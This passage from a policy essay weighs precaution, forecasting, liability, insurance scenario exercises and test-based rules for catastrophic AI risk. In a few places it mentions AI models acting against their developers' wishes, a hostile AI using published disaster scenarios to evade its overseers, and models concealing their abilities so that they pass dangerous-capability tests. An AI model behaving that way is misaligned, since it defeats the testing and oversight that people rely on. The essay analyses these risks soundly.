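The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people have mostly made the world safer by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. He opposed the demand for trial without error, which allows nobody to try anything until they have shown that it is harmless. In one of the book's examples, a jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than at rest, but regular exercise lowers the overall risk, so banning jogging because of the danger during a run would lead to more deaths.

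Precaution also causes deaths that incident databases don't record. Investigators can identify people killed by a drug that a regulator approved, but when a regulator delays a drug that would have saved people, nobody counts their deaths as casualties of the delay. Safety rules also leave people with less money to spend on their own health and safety. The economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi (1999) estimated that every $15 million in regulatory costs leads to one extra death.

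On that estimate, the $1 billion safeguard would cause about 67 deaths a year. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, halving its probability would save more than 67 lives a year on average whenever the yearly risk is above 0.013 percent. The hidden deaths are therefore a fairly weak objection to a cheap safeguard, but they matter much more if the safeguard is a delay. Suppose holding back a medical AI system causes 10,000 deaths a year, a loss of $100 billion at $10 million a life. If the delay halves the risk of a $1 trillion harm, the break-even risk is 20 percent a year, 100 times the figure for the $1 billion safeguard.

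People can learn from trial and error only if they survive the errors. Wildavsky's answer was to make many small trials in different places, so that errors stay small, and to build resilience, the general ability to cope with trouble and recover from it. He accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. But most surprises don't meet those conditions, and money spent preparing for the wrong disaster can't be used to respond to the one that happens.

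This argument is persuasive for harms that first occur on a small scale, but much less persuasive for harms that may not, such as an engineered virus or a flaw that many copies of a model share.

### Declining to use the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an article in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

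Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. They can also reason from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and physics relates an impact's size to its effects, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38 percent. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

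Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Showing that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 questions would be enough, so a habit of exaggerating rare risks can be detected. The objection still holds for AI, because a good record on bank failures and earthquakes might not carry over to it.

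Tokson replies that the components of an AI catastrophe have precedents. Computers already outperform people at chess and Go, existing AI models sometimes act against their developers' wishes, and capable species have driven weaker ones extinct. An analyst can estimate the probability of each component and multiply the estimates. But these examples don't establish rates. If each of three components is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of up to 1,000, about the spread that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

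One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, is also a claim about an event without a reference class. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a commenter on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it comes from a view about government rather than from the lack of data.

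They prefer measures that build resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and disease. These measures also have everyday benefits, which lower the break-even risk. Suppose a $1 billion programme to detect outbreaks saves $0.8 billion a year by catching ordinary diseases earlier. Its net cost is $0.2 billion, and if it also halves the risk of a $1 trillion pandemic, the break-even risk falls from 0.2 to 0.04 percent. If the ordinary savings exceed $1 billion, the programme is worth having even if the pandemic never comes. But resilience helps only with harms that people can survive and contain, and a government that buys only measures with everyday benefits will neglect any catastrophe that has no everyday version.

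Tokson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has frequency data on AI catastrophes. Tokson concludes that governments should guard against the worst outcomes, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people based on a guess. More incidents of the kind seen so far wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what to do while the probability is unknown.

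### Liability when the company can't pay

A government could also leave the choice of safeguards to companies and make them pay for any harm they cause. Companies know their own technology better than regulators do, and a company that expected to pay for all the harm would buy every safeguard worth its cost. This can fail, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), because a company that can't pay for the full harm, or may never be sued, has too little reason to be careful.

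In the example, a company that can pay at most $20 billion stands to lose only that much in the $1 trillion catastrophe. Halving the risk is worth 0.5 × p × $20 billion a year to the company, so it will spend $1 billion only if p exceeds 10 percent. For any risk between 0.2 and 10 percent, the safeguard is worth buying, but liability doesn't give the company enough reason to buy it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, judged that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company could pay that much themselves, but that many of the start-ups might go bankrupt. The start-ups' finances have changed a great deal since then, but Anthropic still warned investors in October 2026 that its insurance might not cover a catastrophic AI incident and that there might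 be no single insurer able to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). A $1 trillion harm would also have exceeded the net assets of each of the four large companies.

Trout doesn't think inability to pay is the main problem, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout thinks the race for a potentially enormous market matters more to them. If that is right, even a company able to pay for any harm it caused might take too little care.

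In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge companies in advance for some of the catastrophic damages they could not pay. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. Suppose one such case in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, so an average of 999 smaller cases come first. To recover the $980 billion that a company with $20 billion could not pay, courts would have to charge about $981 million in each smaller case.

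But if only one case in a million ends in catastrophe, the right charge is about $980,000. Juries would need to know how likely such a case was to end in catastrophe, and two analysts could reasonably differ by a factor of 1,000 on the Hugging Face break-in. Defenders of the proposal could argue that even the lower charge is better than none. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and rarely at more than nine times the ordinary damages, so the proposal would require a change in the law. It could also discourage openness. Pilots report near misses partly because doing so protects them from punishment, but a company that might owe $981 million for a near miss has a strong reason not to disclose it.

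Other proposals seek more money to pay for damage. One published by Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay, which would give each a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. Trout (2024) had earlier suggested a compulsory insurance programme, with a fee for each training run that rises with the computing power used. A fee paid in advance doesn't depend on whether the company could survive a lawsuit, but setting the right fee requires an estimate of the risk.

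### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Each year, the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack in detail and requires insurers to calculate what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

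All but the smallest insurers have been required to participate since 2017, and at least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond. In one scenario, a release of radioactive material from nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism insurance programme.

The exercise produces an estimate of H, the loss if the scenario happens, but not of p, its annual probability. With a loss of $240 billion, a $1 billion safeguard that halves the risk pays for itself if p is above 0.83 percent, but the insurers' answers don't show whether it is that high. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible scenarios. It could do that only if underwriters also estimated probabilities, because a loss estimate can be accurate even when the scenario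 is absurd.

The Treasury checks the totals against estimates from state regulators, which can catch errors in arithmetic or coverage but not a mistaken assumption that everyone shares. As a harder test, the Treasury could send insurers a description of a real event, such as a large cloud failure, within days of it happening, collect their estimates and compare them with the claims they eventually paid. Insured losses would still be only part of the harm. The 2020 SolarWinds attack was a serious matter for US national security, but insurance covered little of the damage.

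Insurers' past performance is another check. Trout finds that they usually cope with new catastrophic risks they have recognised and do very badly with those they haven't. Life insurers plan for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while many property insurers had not realised they were exposed and lost heavily. Cyber insurers kept their losses to about a third of premiums in 2017, despite two major worldwide attacks, but their policies excluded or limited many catastrophic losses, so this is weaker evidence that they can price a catastrophe. The pandemic comparison is better evidence, and it supports writing more scenarios, because the worst losses came from a danger that some insurers had not listed.

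### Adding probabilities to the stories

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take the step that the terrorism exercise leaves out. Their procedure has four steps.

1. An agency writes a detailed account of an imaginary catastrophe, including points at which somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and its cost.
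3. The agency adds these estimates to those for catastrophes that have really happened, and publishes the result.
4. It writes a new story and repeats the process for as long as another round seems worth its cost.

The writers and underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Writers have to think of something new and frightening, and someone who has just spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to say that it will almost certainly never happen.

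For each imagined catastrophe, the yearly rate λ times the average loss ξ gives the expected yearly loss. An analyst who doesn't go through the procedure has some chance π of thinking of the catastrophe anyway, and so makes an average error of

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

If the underwriters judge that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, it adds $1 billion a year to the estimate. An analyst who has a 30 percent chance of thinking of the catastrophe unaided will leave out an average of $700 million a year.

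But the formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the underwriters have set the probability ten times too high, the true figure is $100 million, and the analyst's average of $300 million is closer to it than their estimate is. The paper acknowledges that there is "no reality check" on an imagined catastrophe. It allows for random errors in the loss estimates, but these cancel out over many scenarios, unlike a shared bias. It also finds that overly anxious underwriters could lead a regulator to delay AI needlessly.

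Detailed stories may themselves bias estimates of probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people rated an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The first can't be more likely, because it is one case of the second. Carpenter and colleagues want rich detail because it helps underwriters estimate losses and reveals ways to prevent the disaster, but that detail can also make the disaster seem more likely than it is.

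An agency could test for this by asking one group of underwriters to estimate the probability of the detailed story, and another the probability of any event of that type, described in a single sentence. If the detailed version gets the higher probability, the estimates are unreliable. The agency could also ask about smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as whether an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, and score the underwriters' answers. The scores would measure their skill with common events better than with catastrophes. To check the writers, the agency could count how many of each year's real incidents resembled a story already on file. US nuclear regulators' models missed 30 percent of the important precursors over a decade, and a new programme for AI would probably miss more.

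The authors also mention two dangers in publishing the stories. Attackers could learn from them, and an AI system with hostile aims might read them and choose an action its overseers had not imagined. Keeping some stories private would reduce both dangers, but fewer people could then check the work.

### Asking experts which safeguards would work

A smaller Delphi study looked at the safeguards instead of the risk. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts on behalf of the research organisation RAND in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated how desirable and feasible 11 types of legal and policy measure were. They rated most as uncertain on both counts and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They thought the most promising measures were incentives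 to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what the least promising.

The study gives no probability of catastrophe, so it can't show which side of the break-even line a safeguard is on. Its feasibility scores are closer to evidence about f, since a rule that a government never passes or enforces removes none of the risk. But a low score is not a reason to think that a measure would fail if a government adopted it.

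Some of these judgments are easy to check because they concern what governments will do. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years and saw more hope in the states and in voluntary measures. Since then, California has passed SB 53 and six companies have volunteered to hire outside auditors, which fits the forecast so far. It is harder to check whether the favoured measures reduce risk. Researchers could compare how many serious flaws outsiders find at companies that do and don't reward disclosure, but a company where they find more flaws may simply have more of them.

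### How much evidence each rule needs

Reporting duties, requirements triggered by tests, and limits on release differ greatly in how much a government has to know before it can justify them.

| Rule | What a government needs to know first | What the rule costs if the risk is negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report incidents and near misses | Which events would be informative | Staff time and paperwork |
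| A model that fails a test needs extra safeguards | Which abilities are dangerous, and how well the test detects them | Safeguards on harmless models |
| Nobody may release certain models | Roughly how likely and how large the harm is, and how far the limit would reduce it | The benefits of those models |

Reporting duties are valuable because a report may change a later decision. Suppose a government thinks annual risks of 2 percent and 0.02 percent are equally likely. It should buy the $1 billion safeguard, since the possible gain is ten times the possible waste. If it could find out which figure was right, it would avoid wasting $0.9 billion in the half of cases where the risk is the lower one, so the answer is worth $450 million a year. A reporting system with only a 2 percent chance of providing that answer would be worth $9 million a year, more than the whole terrorism insurance programme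 costs to run.

That value depends on whether companies report near misses, which existing AI laws mostly don't cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a national database modelled on the aviation reporting system, partly to give insurers data they lack on how often losses occur. To provide that data, at least some of the reporting would have to be compulsory, because voluntary reports don't give reliable counts.

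**Requirements triggered by tests.** These rules depend on a question that a laboratory can answer, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon, instead of on the probability of a catastrophe. The government still needs a reason to think the ability is dangerous and a test that detects it. Suppose one new model in ten has the ability, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also flags 20 percent of the others. Two-thirds of the flagged models will lack the ability, while about one in 70 of the models that pass will have it.

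With a test like that, requiring extra monitoring of every model that fails is reasonable because a false alarm imposes only a modest burden. Banning every model that fails would mostly ban harmless ones. Neither rule would address the dangerous models that pass. Some may pass because the testers didn't think of the right question or, as Carpenter and colleagues note, because the model conceals what it can do.

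**Limits on release** require the government to estimate almost everything in the break-even formula, including the benefits that people would lose. A rule-out standard moves the work to the developer but doesn't make the evidence easier to find. Showing from experience that the yearly risk is below 0.2 percent would take 1,500 years, so the standard would amount to a ban unless regulators also accepted tests and arguments about how the model works.

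Whether a limit is worthwhile depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a model would bring benefits of $100 billion a year, an open-ended ban has to prevent more than $100 billion of expected harm a year to be worthwhile. A two-week delay costs about $4 billion and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points. That might be plausible if testers have just found something alarming and can investigate it in two weeks. It is much less plausible if they have no particular test to run, because the model will be just as dangerous when the delay ends.
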